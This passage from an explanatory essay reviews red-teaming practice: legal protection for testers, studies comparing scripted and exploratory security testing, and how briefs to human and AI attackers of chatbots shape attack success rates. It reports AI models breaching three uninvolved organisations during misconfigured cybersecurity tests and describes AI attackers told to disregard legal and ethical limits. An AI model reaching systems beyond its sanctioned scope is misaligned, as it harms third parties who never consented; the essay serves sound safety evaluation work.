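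Someone with bad intentions could still pose as a researcher, so the proposal withdraws protection from testers who cause real harm or ignore the disclosure rules. This seems reasonable for the legal promise, because a court can examine a tester's conduct afterwards. It helps less with account access, because the company has to decide within hours whether to cut someone off.

In a second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues added a procedure for reporting flaws. Testers would submit standard reports and follow agreed rules of engagement. Companies would run disclosure programmes that legally protect testers who report a broad range of flaws. A coordination centre would pass reports on to other affected companies, since the same attack often works on models from several developers.

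After seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to some research on model vulnerabilities and safety, but the limits of that protection remained unclear. Researchers still can't count on other companies to answer requests for permission. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, which outsiders can use but not download. None responded, so the researchers left those models out and tested five models whose licences permit such attacks, plus one proprietary family they had authorised access to.

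A company that doesn't reply hasn't necessarily refused, and the study does not report how many companies the researchers approached or why they got no reply. But it shows how uncertainty about permission can affect published results even without a lawsuit. Careful researchers avoid models they don't have permission to attack, while less careful ones test them anyway and may hesitate to publish. A company that ignores requests can therefore be left out of a comparison that includes its more open competitors. The outside evaluators who wrote to the developers in 2026 were still asking for protection from retaliation.

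Testers' permission also has to match what the test setup lets them do. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that AI models had entered the systems of real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic's models breached three organisations, in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A sponsor can state the scope in the instructions, or enforce it by making all other systems unreachable. A human tester who strays towards a stranger's computer may notice and stop, but a sponsor can't rely on an AI model to do so. The affected organisations had not agreed to any test, and a correct list of targets in the instructions did not protect them if the setup let the models reach their systems.

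## Do software and security testers find more when they are less directed?

After deciding what testers may access, a sponsor must also decide whether to give them a script. Several groups of researchers have compared how much people find when testing the same software with and without one. Testers without a script usually found more per hour, but on three systems those with a script did better.

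Even the less directed testers in these comparisons knew which software to test and what kind of fault to look for, so the results apply only to freedom of method. They don't show what testers would find if they also chose the objective.

### Sixty-two students and a medical records system

*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compared scripted and exploratory penetration testing in a graduate course at North Carolina State University. The target was OpenMRS, a medical records system that clinics and hospitals use in countries such as Haiti and Tanzania. It has almost four million lines of code.

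The scripted tests followed a public checklist from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation. In one test, the tester logs in as an administrator and creates a user account with the password "Passw0rd". The system should reject the password because it is among the 10,000 most common. Students wrote 86 of the final 131 tests, and researchers wrote the other 45. Two people ran each test, and a third ran it if their results differed.

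For the exploratory part, 62 students each spent three hours attacking the system however they liked, while recording a video and describing aloud what they found. They submitted 484 reports. Researchers removed duplicates and anything they could not reproduce, and split reports that covered several vulnerabilities.

| Result | Scripted | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 37 | 185 |
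| Of these, more severe | 32 | 165 |
| Found by no other method in the study | 11 | 157 |
| Average found per hour | 0.69 | 2.22 |
| Categories covered in OWASP's list of ten major risks | 9 | 7 |

(The paper's text puts the exploratory total at 229 in places, but its tables give 185.)

The totals of 37 and 185 are not a fair comparison of the two methods, because the researchers did not equalise the effort. The exploratory total took 186 hours of student work and would probably have been lower in a smaller class. Adding people would have helped scripted testing less, since they would mostly have repeated the same tests. The students wrote more than 390 scripted tests, many of them duplicates.

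The hourly rates are a better comparison, and the difference between them was statistically significant. They are based on figures that 12 student teams reported for each method, and when two students found the same vulnerability, both counted it. Dividing the 185 distinct vulnerabilities by 186 hours gives about one an hour, not including the time researchers spent sorting the reports. Students also had to write the tests for the scripted assignments, which presumably explains some of the lower rate.

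The order of the work favoured exploration too. Most students had little security experience when the course began, but the exploratory exercise came at the end. By then they had written scripts for the same system, run automated scanners on it and studied the checklist. *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course* (Elder, Shu and colleagues, 2021) suggests that organising the course around the checklist may have given students a deeper understanding of a wider range of security topics. The experiment tested exploration only after a semester of directed work on the same system, so it doesn't show how well the students would have explored at the start.

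Much of the exploratory total also came from one type of flaw. Of the 185 flaws the students found this way, 119 were injection flaws, which let an attacker enter commands where the system expects data. Of these, 100 were cross-site scripting, where the tester types program code into a field, such as one on a patient's form, and the system runs it when somebody opens the record. A tester who has found one such field will naturally try the next. Elder and colleagues counted flaws separately if developers could fix them separately, which is reasonable, but it gives a high count to anyone who finds a trick that works in many parts of the system. Without the injection flaws, exploratory testing still leads by 66 to 32.

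### An earlier study with the opposite result

The study was a replication of work that Austin and colleagues published in 2011 and 2013. They had compared the same methods on three smaller medical records systems, and scripted testing found more on all three. The table uses the figures that Elder and colleagues give for both studies.

| System | Scripted: found | Scripted: per hour | Exploratory: found | Exploratory: per hour |
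|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEMR (Austin) | 63 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Tolven eCHR (Austin) | 36 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.00 |
| PatientOS (Austin) | 37 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.07 |
| OpenMRS (Elder) | 37 | 0.69 | 185 | 2.22 |

One likely reason for the reversal is the number of testers. Six people spent a combined 30 hours exploring OpenEMR, but only one person explored each of the other two systems, for 15 and 14 hours. If a lone tester finds nothing in 15 hours, it is hard to tell whether the method or the tester is at fault.

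The scripts also differed. In the earlier work, 58 of the 137 scripted tests for each system concerned logging, which is how a system records who did what. The scripts found 136 vulnerabilities, and 99 of these were logging failures. Without those failures, the scripts lead by 37 to 13 across the three systems. In both studies, much of the winning method's lead came from one kind of flaw that was widespread in the software.

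Four systems with opposite results are too few to predict how a fifth would turn out. Elder and colleagues write that statistically sound conclusions about the number of vulnerabilities would require at least 10 to 20 more applications. For OpenMRS alone, data collection kept four graduate students busy for eleven months full-time and another twenty months part-time, counting all their time together.

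### Who pays for the script?

Experiments on ordinary software faults are easier to repeat. Three used jEdit, a free text editor in which researchers had planted extra faults.

Juha Itkonen, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius ran the first experiment in 2007 with 79 students in Helsinki. Each student spent 90 minutes testing one part of the editor with scripts they had written beforehand, and another 90 minutes testing a different part without scripts. Itkonen and Mäntylä repeated the experiment in *Are Test Cases Needed?* (2013) with 51 students from a later year, who tested smaller parts of the editor and had no time limit.

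In *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014) recruited 24 professional testers and 46 students. Half tested freely for 90 minutes, while the other half had 90 minutes to both write and run their test scripts.

| Experiment | Time for free testing | Time for scripted testing | Faults per free tester | Faults per scripted tester | False reports |
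|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 2007 | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours, after about 7 hours of writing | 7.04 | 6.37 | About twice as many with scripts |
| Helsinki, repeat | 4.6 hours on average | 5.4 hours on average, after 14.1 hours of writing | 5.47 | 6.06 | 1.84 per free tester, 2.90 per scripted tester |
| Afzal and colleagues | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours, including writing | 8.34 | 1.83 | No significant difference |

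In the Helsinki experiments, neither difference in the number of faults found was statistically significant. In the experiment by Afzal and colleagues, the free testers found more than four times as many faults as the scripted testers, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The results almost certainly differ mainly because of the time needed to write scripts. Scripted and free testers found about the same number of faults when scripts could be written beforehand, but testers who had to write them during the 90 minutes had little time left to run the tests.

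A hospital that tests its chatbot only once should count all the time spent writing the script. One that runs the same script after every update can spread that time over several rounds, but the script still may not find faults faster than free testing. In the second Helsinki experiment, running the scripts took an average of 5.35 hours, against 4.58 for free testing, before counting any of the writing. If those times stayed the same in later rounds, scripted testing would always take longer in total. A sponsor would need another reason to use scripts, such as wanting to repeat exactly the same checks.

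The scripts may not have needed 14 hours to write, though. The students' marks depended partly on the quality of their scripts, so they had a reason to polish them. They also reported their own hours, and nearly all did the scripted testing first. Experienced test writers at a company might need much less time.

In all three experiments, the scripted testers wrote their own scripts and could use what they learned from writing them. In companies, different people often write and run the scripts. The experiments don't show how well testers would do with a script written by someone else, which is what a tester with the hospital's fully scripted brief would have.

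Developsense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, a critique by a writer on software testing, finds serious problems in the 2007 experiment. It also criticises the common view that exploratory testing is a technique. The experiments partly avoid this mistake, because the researchers taught all participants the same techniques, such as trying values at the edge of the permitted range, and these could be used with or without a script. The free testers also received a charter listing the features to cover, so they did not work at the freest of the five levels of exploration.

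Free testers may also uncover faults that are harder to find. In the experiment by Afzal and colleagues, 35% of the faults that free testers found appeared only when somebody combined two or more inputs or actions, compared with 21% of those that scripted testers found. But the scripted testers found only 13 such faults, and people who are short of time may do the easy tests first. The 2007 experiment found no significant difference in the types of fault.

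In the OpenMRS study, about 89% of the exploratory findings and 86% of the scripted ones were in the more severe group. The free testers found many more vulnerabilities in that group because they found more of all kinds. So the case that free testers find more in the same time is fairly good, at least when that time includes writing the test scripts, but the case that they find worse problems is weak.

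### Does a script cover more ground?

On OpenMRS, scripted testing covered nine of OWASP's ten categories and exploratory testing covered seven. The study did not set out to find outdated components, the tenth category. Elder and colleagues conclude that a systematic method may be better for a sponsor who wants to cover the important types of vulnerability.

Their own table gives little support for this. The two extra categories are server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests on the attacker's behalf, and failures of software and data integrity. The scripts found a single vulnerability across these two categories, which the researchers had placed in both. Without it, the two methods would have covered the same seven categories.

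A better argument for scripts is that the sponsor knows what the testers checked. The 131 scripted tests covered 63 of the 87 checklist items that applied to OpenMRS, so anybody could list the other 24. The 62 testers who worked without scripts left videos and reports, but somebody would have to watch about 186 hours of video to find out what they had not tried.

A script covers only what its author thought of or copied from a checklist. The basic level of OWASP's checklist has two items on logging. The OpenMRS scripts found three logging failures, while testers working without scripts found nine. Students tended to write tests for the easier security concepts, and the researchers wrote 45 more tests to fill the gaps.

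In the second Helsinki experiment, free and scripted testing found a similar number of faults once the researchers pooled everyone's results. Of the 46 known faults that students found, free testing revealed 40 and scripted testing 44. The average tester found only five or six with either method, so the high totals came mostly from having many testers.

Ghazi and colleagues interviewed practitioners in Sweden, who saw coverage as a major weakness of free testing. One said "the sense of coverage is much lower" than after ticking off 100 scripted tests. The practitioners rated the two freest levels poorly for tracing coverage but rated the medium level well, where a charter can list the functions to cover. If they are right, a sponsor can get much of the coverage benefit of scripts by giving testers a list of areas and letting them decide what to do in each.

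### Getting the same result twice

Developers often have to see a fault themselves before they can repair it. The Swedish practitioners rated faults from freestyle testing as hard to reproduce, those from fully scripted testing as easy, and those from the levels in between as neutral. One participant said that developers want very detailed steps, but "when you focus on the reproducing you lose the exploration".

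They also preferred directed testing for checking that a product conforms to standards and laws, because a free tester might miss a requirement. One participant said that a company needs similar performance tests each time to compare one version of its software with the next. These are opinions, but comparing versions does require the same test, whatever the experiments show about the number of faults found.

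The three jEdit experiments don't suggest that free testers submit sloppier reports. False reports (duplicates, incomprehensible reports and reports of faults that didn't exist) were more common with scripts in both Helsinki experiments and about equally common in the third. These results show only whether a report was valid, not whether a second free tester would have found the same fault or whether a developer could easily follow the steps.

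In the OpenMRS study, each student who found a vulnerability had to write a test that would let somebody else reproduce it. This takes less writing than full scripting, because testers write steps only for problems they have found. The researchers still had to remove five exploratory findings that were not reproducible, after feedback from the OpenMRS developers. Scripted tests were not always repeatable either, and the researchers needed a third person when two people ran the same test and got different results.

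Participants in the focus groups suggested a similar sequence. Testers would explore early in development, while they were still learning how the system works, and turn some of their discoveries into scripts. Closer to release, the company would rerun the scripts to check that later changes had not broken anything.

*A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory Testing* (2017), a follow-up at the telecoms company Ericsson, used such preferences to divide up testing time. It recommended spending 21% of the available time on fully scripted tests, mostly to verify requirements and make faults reproducible. The calculation combined practitioners' ratings of each level of exploration with their priorities. The figure therefore reflects what people at Ericsson believed and wanted, and other companies have no particular reason to adopt it.

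### How much depends on the tester

Free testing seems to demand more skill, because nobody tells the tester what to do next. In the experiment by Afzal and colleagues, the professionals averaged about four years of testing experience and the students had a few months. Among free testers, the median professional found nine faults and the median student found six. Among scripted testers, the medians were 2.5 and one. Neither difference between professionals and students was statistically significant, but only 12 professionals used each method, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

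The students without scripts also did better than the professionals with them. This doesn't mean that experience is unimportant, because the professionals had to write their scripts within the 90 minutes, and the researchers had chosen only students who did well in their course.

*An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019) describes a 2018 study by Votipka and colleagues, based on 25 interviews, of how hackers and software testers look for vulnerabilities. According to the summary in *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning* (2021), the two groups follow a similar process but bring different experience to it, which may explain why their results differ. Security experience is important, but the overall result improves when the people involved have varied experience. Interviews can't show how large this improvement is.

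Using a team with varied experience is also consistent with the results on numbers of testers. Itkonen and Mäntylä cite a 2004 review of testing experiments which concluded that combining several people's results reveals more faults than combining several techniques. One of the Swedish practitioners similarly said that "every time we get new people in the team, we find new defects". Others pointed out that a newcomer without knowledge of the field may struggle with the freest kinds of testing. One suggested a mentor who tells the newcomer what to explore and answers questions, which provides some direction without a script.

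Adding testers may be more useful than giving each tester more hours. In the second Helsinki experiment, students who spent longer on scripted testing tended to find more faults. In free testing, time spent had almost no relation to the number of faults found (a correlation of 0.025, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Perhaps free testers run out of ideas, as one of the OpenMRS student teams suspected. Or weaker testers may have taken longer to find the same faults, in which case extra hours would still have helped each of them. An experimenter would have to assign the hours at random to find out.

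Habit can also limit testers. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), an interview study of security professionals, found that they distinguish between searching for known vulnerabilities and hunting for new ones. When they test a company's internal network, they look for known problems and would not consider spending days bombarding its login server with malformed input in the hope of finding a new flaw. Focusing on known problems is usually a sensible use of a client's money. But a client who wants testers to hunt for new flaws in such a server should say so, because they are unlikely to do it just because the rules allow it.

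## What do the instructions to human testers of AI models change?

A penetration tester is usually looking for a way into a system, but someone testing a chatbot could be looking for insults, bad medical advice, instructions for a crime or a stranger's home address. The sponsor has to decide whether to tell testers which of these to look for, and AI developers have made this decision in very different ways.

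Anthropic left most of the choice of topic to its testers, who were crowdworkers (people who do short paid tasks online). *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the 38,961 attacks they made on language models of three sizes and four types. Their goal was to "make the AI behave badly". Anthropic encouraged them to ask open questions on sensitive subjects instead of trying to make the model swear. It suggested a few topics, such as getting help with a bank robbery or drawing out stereotypes about other cultures, and invited testers to make up their own.

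Ganguli and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types did not. The largest of these models had 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and we can infer little about current models from the finding. The study's instructions to testers are more relevant today, and researchers were still experimenting with them in 2026.

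DeepMind gave testers of its Sparrow chatbot a much narrower job in the same year. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) shows the screen they saw.

A tester of the chatbot Sparrow saw one rule on the screen, for example that Sparrow must not make assumptions about the user. She picked a topic on which Sparrow might break that rule, held a "reasonable conversation" and tried to steer it towards a breach, then reported whether she had succeeded. Sparrow would break this rule if it assumed that a user was a woman because the user mentioned a wedding dress. Anthropic told its testers to make an AI behave badly, and few of them would have thought to look for such an assumption.

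Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, added more instructions to the single rule. The table compares their Google DeepMind project with four others. Details of the briefs from Anthropic, Meta and the South Korean university KAIST come from Feffer and colleagues.

| Exercise | What the sponsor fixed | What it left to the testers |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2021 | Three kinds of offensive language, each with a definition; no openly offensive wording; at most 30 words per message | Topic and approach |
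| Anthropic, 2022 | Harmful behaviour of some kind; one topic per conversation | Type of harm, topic and approach |
| Sparrow, 2022 | One rule to break in a reasonable conversation | Topic and approach |
| STAR, 2024 | One rule, how hard to push, a situation and sometimes a demographic group | Topic, wording and when to stop |
| KAIST, 2026 | Stereotypes about South Korea's provincial universities | Which stereotype to try and how, with optional hint cards |

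None of these sponsors gave testers steps to follow, so even the most detailed brief reaches only about the medium level on the five-level scale used in software testing.

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods for attacking AI models, 38 of them with human attackers and 190 automated. Among the human exercises they sorted by target, 21 named particular categories of harm and five left the harm open. Sixteen put no limits on the testers' methods and four did. This sorting is a little generous, since it counts Meta's exercise as unlimited even though its testers had to avoid swearing and keep their messages short. Sponsors therefore usually set the goal and let the testers choose the method, as in an attack test at a bank.

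The review identifies thirteen ways in which instructions vary. Two companies testing the same chatbot for the same harm could differ on almost all of them. Five correspond roughly to decisions that arise in any test: how narrowly the sponsor names the risk, what system the testers attack, what they may not do, how long they have and what form their reports take. Three concern the text of the instructions: its length, examples and definitions of harm. The other five are the testers' expertise, their role, how success is judged, whether testers work at the same time, and their incentives.

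### Briefs assembled from parts

For STAR, a program assembled each tester's instructions from up to five parts:

- a rule from the developer's content policy, such as not helping people to get hold of dangerous goods;
- a level of pressure, from low to high;
- a situation to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment;
- a topic, which the tester chose before starting;
- for the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target, by race, gender or both.

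At the highest level of pressure, testers could beg, threaten, trick or coerce the chatbot. Those who couldn't think of a topic could ask for a random suggestion. Google DeepMind encouraged them to continue for 10 to 15 turns, but they decided when to stop, and the average was about 16. In January 2024, 227 testers produced 8,360 dialogues this way. (Another passage in the paper puts the number of testers at 286.)

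The hospital could do the same with its appointment chatbot. Suppose it has three rules, three levels of pressure and four situations, such as a patient rebooking or a relative asking for directions. That makes 36 combinations, or 360 conversations at ten each. Because every conversation tests one rule at one level in one situation, the same 360 give the hospital 120 conversations per rule, 120 per level and 90 per situation. This is why Weidinger and colleagues can claim that their method gives more detail at no extra cost. Each combination still has only ten conversations, though, and testers can keep only so many instructions in mind, so STAR gave them no more than five.

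The design let the researchers detect a pattern they could easily have missed. The chatbot was not significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about one race than another, or about one gender than another. But combinations of race and gender explained its failures better than race and gender did separately, and it did worse on some groups of non-white women. Detecting this requires a reasonable number of attacks on every combination, which testers who choose their own targets may not provide. STAR spread its attacks fairly evenly across the groups, except where the researchers could not recruit enough testers, for instance for attacks concerning non-binary people.

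Weidinger and colleagues also expected people to know the stereotypes about their own group best, so they assigned half of the attacks on each group to its members. Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of cases and outsiders in 29%, which was not a significant difference.

In the same comparison, members got the chatbot to break at least one rule in 41% of cases and outsiders in 35%, so a fair number of attacks missed the assigned rule but broke another. A strict reading of the brief would have excluded these failures, but the researchers recorded them by asking every tester, at the end of each dialogue, whether the chatbot had broken any other rule. The question covered only rules that Google DeepMind had already written, so testers had no option on the form for odd behaviour that no rule covered.

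Even when the instructions named a rule, judges disagreed about what counted as breaking it, such as whether a story containing stereotypes promotes them, or whether bull riding is a dangerous activity. Two people rated each dialogue on a four-point scale, and a third was added when their ratings were at least two points apart. Agreement was moderate, at 0.50 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Judges who belonged to the targeted group found a breach in 50% of the hate-speech dialogues, against 41% for other judges. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. So even with a careful brief, a sponsor's results can depend on who judges the dialogues.

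### Did the structured briefs cover more?

Weidinger and colleagues compared their STAR dialogues with two earlier collections, one from Anthropic in 2022 and one from a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023. They also included conversations in which ordinary users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. They used software to place all the dialogues on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together, and to divide the map into 20 clusters, which they labelled by hand. They judged by eye that STAR's dialogues covered a comparably broad area and showed little clustering, even though its instructions were more specific.

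They also published the number of dialogues in each cluster, which allows a rough check. The table shows nine of the 20 clusters. The last row is the total for the three largest clusters in each collection, whatever their subject.

| Cluster | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 797 | 35 | 39 | 13 |
| Crime and malicious use | 564 | 277 | 126 | 54 |
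| Gender and race bias, women | 140 | 45 | 1,013 | 65 |
| Racism | 75 | 80 | 645 | 54 |
| Medicine and wellness | 139 | 147 | 564 | 124 |
| Personal and financial data, celebrities | 122 | 494 | 7 | 24 |
| Passwords and account security | 9 | 476 | 10 | 83 |
| Advice and recommendations | 20 | 16 | 52 | 954 |
| Image analysis and software | 1 | 11 | 0 | 426 |
| All 20 clusters | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 | 3,165 |
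| Share in the three largest clusters | 52% | 43% | 56% | 55% |

By this measure, STAR's dialogues were slightly more concentrated than Anthropic's and clearly more concentrated than those from DEF CON. The researchers had aimed at hate speech and stereotypes, and most of the dialogues ended up there, so the concentration doesn't count against the method. The counts support the claim that detailed instructions let a sponsor choose what testers concentrate on, but not the claim that they stop testers from concentrating.

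Even the narrower claim rests on an uncontrolled comparison, because testers were not randomly assigned to an open or a structured brief. The three groups attacked different models in different years, for different rewards, and DEF CON's contestants had three days and a choice of eight models. The map is also based on whole dialogues, including the chatbot's replies, so a model's frequent refusals can form their own cluster. One of the 20 clusters, the largest in the DEF CON collection, consists mostly of refusals and questions about how the developers trained the AI. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the models' style may have influenced the map.

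They write that the Anthropic and DEF CON testers clustered in areas that nobody had described as key targets, but this is only partly right for Anthropic. Its brief gave getting the AI to help with something illegal as an example topic, and requests for help with malicious acts became the largest cluster. The testers may have chosen crime because it comes to mind easily, or because Anthropic had mentioned it. The data can't show which explanation is right, but if it is the second, the clustering reflects the effect of examples more than the effect of open briefs.

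### Forty-five versions of five briefs

An experiment can separate such explanations by changing only the instructions. Feffer and colleagues ran one with AI models in place of human attackers. They used five briefs that Anthropic, Meta, KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute had written for people. An AI model rewrote each brief for three types of harm at three levels of specificity, producing 45 versions.

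The same model then wrote 100 attacks for each version and improved them with a standard procedure that revises an attack in response to the target's answers. The targets were five models with open weights, which anybody can download. This gave 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results. Another AI model scored each answer from 1 to 10, and the attack success rate is the share of attacks whose answers scored 6 or more.

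| Type of harm | Low specificity | Medium specificity | High specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: any loss of control over one's decisions or work; misuse of intellectual property; copying a long passage from a named novel | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical: any injury or damage; loss of life; making the poison ricin | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological: any harm to mental health; self-harm; a particular form of self-harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
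| All | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

The overall figures are weak evidence that a sponsor should be either vague or very precise. Attacks succeeded least often with medium instructions, but this pattern comes entirely from psychological harm. For the other two types of harm, success fell as the instructions became more specific. The differences are also small, since out of a thousand attacks, the broadest instructions produced 22 more successes than the medium ones.

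The effect was larger on some individual models. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions mentioned only physical harm, but about 5% did when they mentioned loss of life or ricin. Feffer and colleagues attribute this to the model's guardrails, which are triggered by dangerous subjects but miss vaguer requests. On an older and smaller model, the success rate for autonomy harms fell from 23.8% to 9.7% as the instructions became more specific. But on GLM-4.7-Flash, which also served as the attacker, instructions of medium specificity had the highest success rate for the same type of harm.

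The experiment assigned the levels of specificity, which is its main strength. But each type of harm has only one example of each level, so specificity and subject change together. Moving from intellectual property in general to one long passage from a novel narrows the instructions, but also replaces many possible tasks with a single one that may be easier or harder for a model. With three such sequences, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to narrowness.

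The meaning of success also varies slightly between levels. The judge checked whether an answer broke ethical, legal or safety guidelines and carried out the task in the attack. A broad brief allows many mild harms, while a brief about ricin aims at a severe one, but the success rate counts both equally. In one published example, the brief was about reproducing a passage from the novel *Snow Crash*, but the attack asked for a short poem about a hacker stealing source code, so a model that wrote the poem would not have reproduced any of the novel.

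### Examples, definitions and length

Other features of the instructions appeared to have larger effects, but the researchers only recorded which versions had these features rather than assigning them.

| Feature of the instructions | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With examples | 25.3% | 18.4% | 20.7% | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 12.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
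| With definitions of harm | 15.8% | 13.8% | 15.5% | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 19.2% | 13.3% | 22.6% | 18.7% |
| Short | 16.9% | 10.9% | 24.3% | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 15.9% | 13.3% | 15.1% | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.9% | 15.7% | 23.2% | 19.2% |

Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition marks a boundary and may trigger a refusal. This is plausible, but only two of the five original briefs contain examples (Anthropic's and the UK institute's) and only two contain definitions (Meta's and the UK institute's). Other features specific to those briefs could be responsible.

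The success rate of attacks may depend heavily on the individual brief. It averaged 21.7% for the pair with examples and 15.1% for the pair with definitions. The institute's brief belongs to both pairs, so the 6.6-point gap must come from the difference between Anthropic's brief and Meta's. If all five briefs account for roughly equal numbers of attacks, each makes up half of its pair, so attacks based on Anthropic's brief must have succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than those based on Meta's.

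These two briefs differ in more than examples and definitions. Meta had told its testers to avoid openly offensive wording and to keep each message within 30 words. At least one rewritten version kept both kinds of restriction, with "illegal" in place of "offensive". Testers who have to be brief and inoffensive can't use some helpful methods, such as a long cover story explaining why a request is harmless. The definitions may have had no effect on the results.

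Gray Swan wrote its brief for security professionals attacking a computer network, and rewriting it for other topics produced odd instructions. In a version about intellectual property, testers were to look for exposed source code without copying any. The resulting attack asked the model to search a leaked collection of code for security risks, which is closer to a defender's job than an attack on the model. The researchers use this case to illustrate why medium-length instructions did worse, but their examples of short and long instructions come from KAIST's and Anthropic's briefs, so the examples differ in more than length.

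### How much do the instructions matter?

Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions account for nearly as much of the variation in success as the choice of target. A typical change in the type of harm named in the instructions multiplied or divided the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by about 1.24, and a typical change of target did so by about 1.31.

This comparison holds for five open models that were all fairly easy to attack. When the researchers added a proprietary frontier model as a sixth target, it resisted far more attacks than the others. By the same calculation, a typical change of target then altered the odds by a factor of about 5.7. A sponsor choosing between similar models might learn as much from changing the brief as from changing the model. If one model is much safer than the rest, that difference is far larger than the effect of any rewording in this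 study.

The repeat experiments with the frontier model also support some effects less strongly than others. When the researchers analysed the model separately as the target, specificity, examples and definitions had statistically significant effects, although the first two only just did, and length had no significant effect. When a version of the frontier model wrote the attacks, specificity and length mattered, but examples and definitions did not clearly matter until the researchers removed the term for the original brief from the statistical analysis. They removed it because every version of a brief shares the same examples and definitions, but without it the analysis cannot separate the effect of an example from that of the rest of the brief.

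### From AI attackers to people

In these simulations, an AI model was given instructions from human exercises and told to follow them carefully and return a list of 20 attacks. A crowdworker with the same instructions might skim them, lose interest after a few conversations, or start by repeating a nasty exchange they remembered having with another chatbot. Feffer and colleagues write that simulations can't replace research with human participants, and present their own as a reason to do more of it.

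Some of the results should apply to human testers better than others. A model that refuses requests that mention a poison will refuse them from a person too, although a resourceful person may never type the word. A definition of harm may make an AI attacker hesitate because its developers trained it to avoid harmful subjects, but for a human tester it mostly clarifies what the sponsor wants. Meta's testers needed one to know whether ordinary rudeness counted as harm.

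Sponsors often give human testers rules about what not to do, such as deleting data, which can keep the testers out of trouble. They commonly tell AI attackers to disregard legal and ethical limits, because the models may otherwise refuse the job.

Older research on people suggests that the wording of instructions matters. Feffer and colleagues cite studies in which telling people to be creative helped them come up with ideas, although the effect depended on the rest of the instructions. Other studies found that clearer instructions change how well crowdworkers perform. None of these studies looked at attacks on AI models. STAR did use human testers, but they all had structured briefs, so its results don't show what the same people would have done with an open one.

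A sponsor could test how instructions affect what testers find at modest cost. The hospital might randomly assign 40 testers to either an open brief or a list of risks, give them all the same chatbot and two hours, and have judges read the transcripts without knowing which instructions each tester received. It should count distinct failures as well as successful attacks, because a tester who makes the chatbot reveal the same appointment 30 times has a high success rate but has found only one problem. The simulations measured only success rates, so they can't show which instructions uncovered the widest range of harms.

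### Familiar failures and unnamed ones

Weidinger and colleagues argue that testers given open-ended instructions tend towards failures that are familiar or easy to provoke, especially if their pay rewards quick results. Collecting more attacks doesn't necessarily help, because new testers may favour the same failures. The Anthropic collection is consistent with this. Over half of its sampled dialogues fall into three clusters, two about crime and malicious requests and one about creative writing and sexually explicit content, while nine dialogues are about passwords.

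Attacks concentrated on a few subjects can still be useful. If a chatbot readily helps with burglary, its developer should want to know, even if the question was obvious. Concentration wastes effort when testers keep finding the same weakness. Cluster counts don't measure how often that happened, because two dialogues about crime may expose different faults, and the same trick may work across different subjects.

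Testers given narrow briefs, such as flags or scripts, miss harms that the sponsor forgot to name. Feffer and colleagues argue that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that its instructions left out. Only seven of STAR's sampled dialogues concern personal and financial data, against 494 from DEF CON, so nobody could conclude from STAR that the chatbot kept such data safe. Google DeepMind could reply that it never set out to test this and that a developer can add a privacy rule next time, but a developer can do that only once somebody has thought of privacy.

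The conversations flagged by users complicate both arguments. About 44% of them concern either advice and recommendations or image analysis and software. Those two subjects make up about 1% or less of the dialogues in each of the three test collections. Testers with open briefs missed these subjects almost as completely as testers with structured ones.

Part of the gap is unsurprising, since users may have flagged answers that were useless or wrong but not dangerous, and STAR's testers couldn't upload files, which ruled out some requests involving images. Still, the chatbot did badly often enough for users to complain, and people whose job was to provoke bad behaviour rarely tried those subjects. This is probably because the sponsors had told them what kind of bad behaviour to look for. Anthropic's testers could choose any topic, but their instructions referred to obnoxious, offensive and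 harmful remarks, which wouldn't include confidently recommending the wrong train.

Even an open brief sets an objective, and its wording can narrow the search without naming a single risk. Readers of a test report can allow for this only if they know what the testers were looking for. Some sponsors publish their full instructions, others withhold them to prevent misuse, and some mention a red team without describing its instructions. A successful attack shows a weakness whatever the brief was, but a low success rate is much harder to interpret without the instructions. Feffer and colleagues go a little far in calling any success rate without them "uninterpretable". Where the exact wording would be dangerous to release, they suggest describing it along the thirteen dimensions from their review. STAR makes public the screen its testers saw but not the specific rules in the content policy behind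 it, so outsiders can't check which harms the list left out.

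## What do competitions and bounties steer testers towards?

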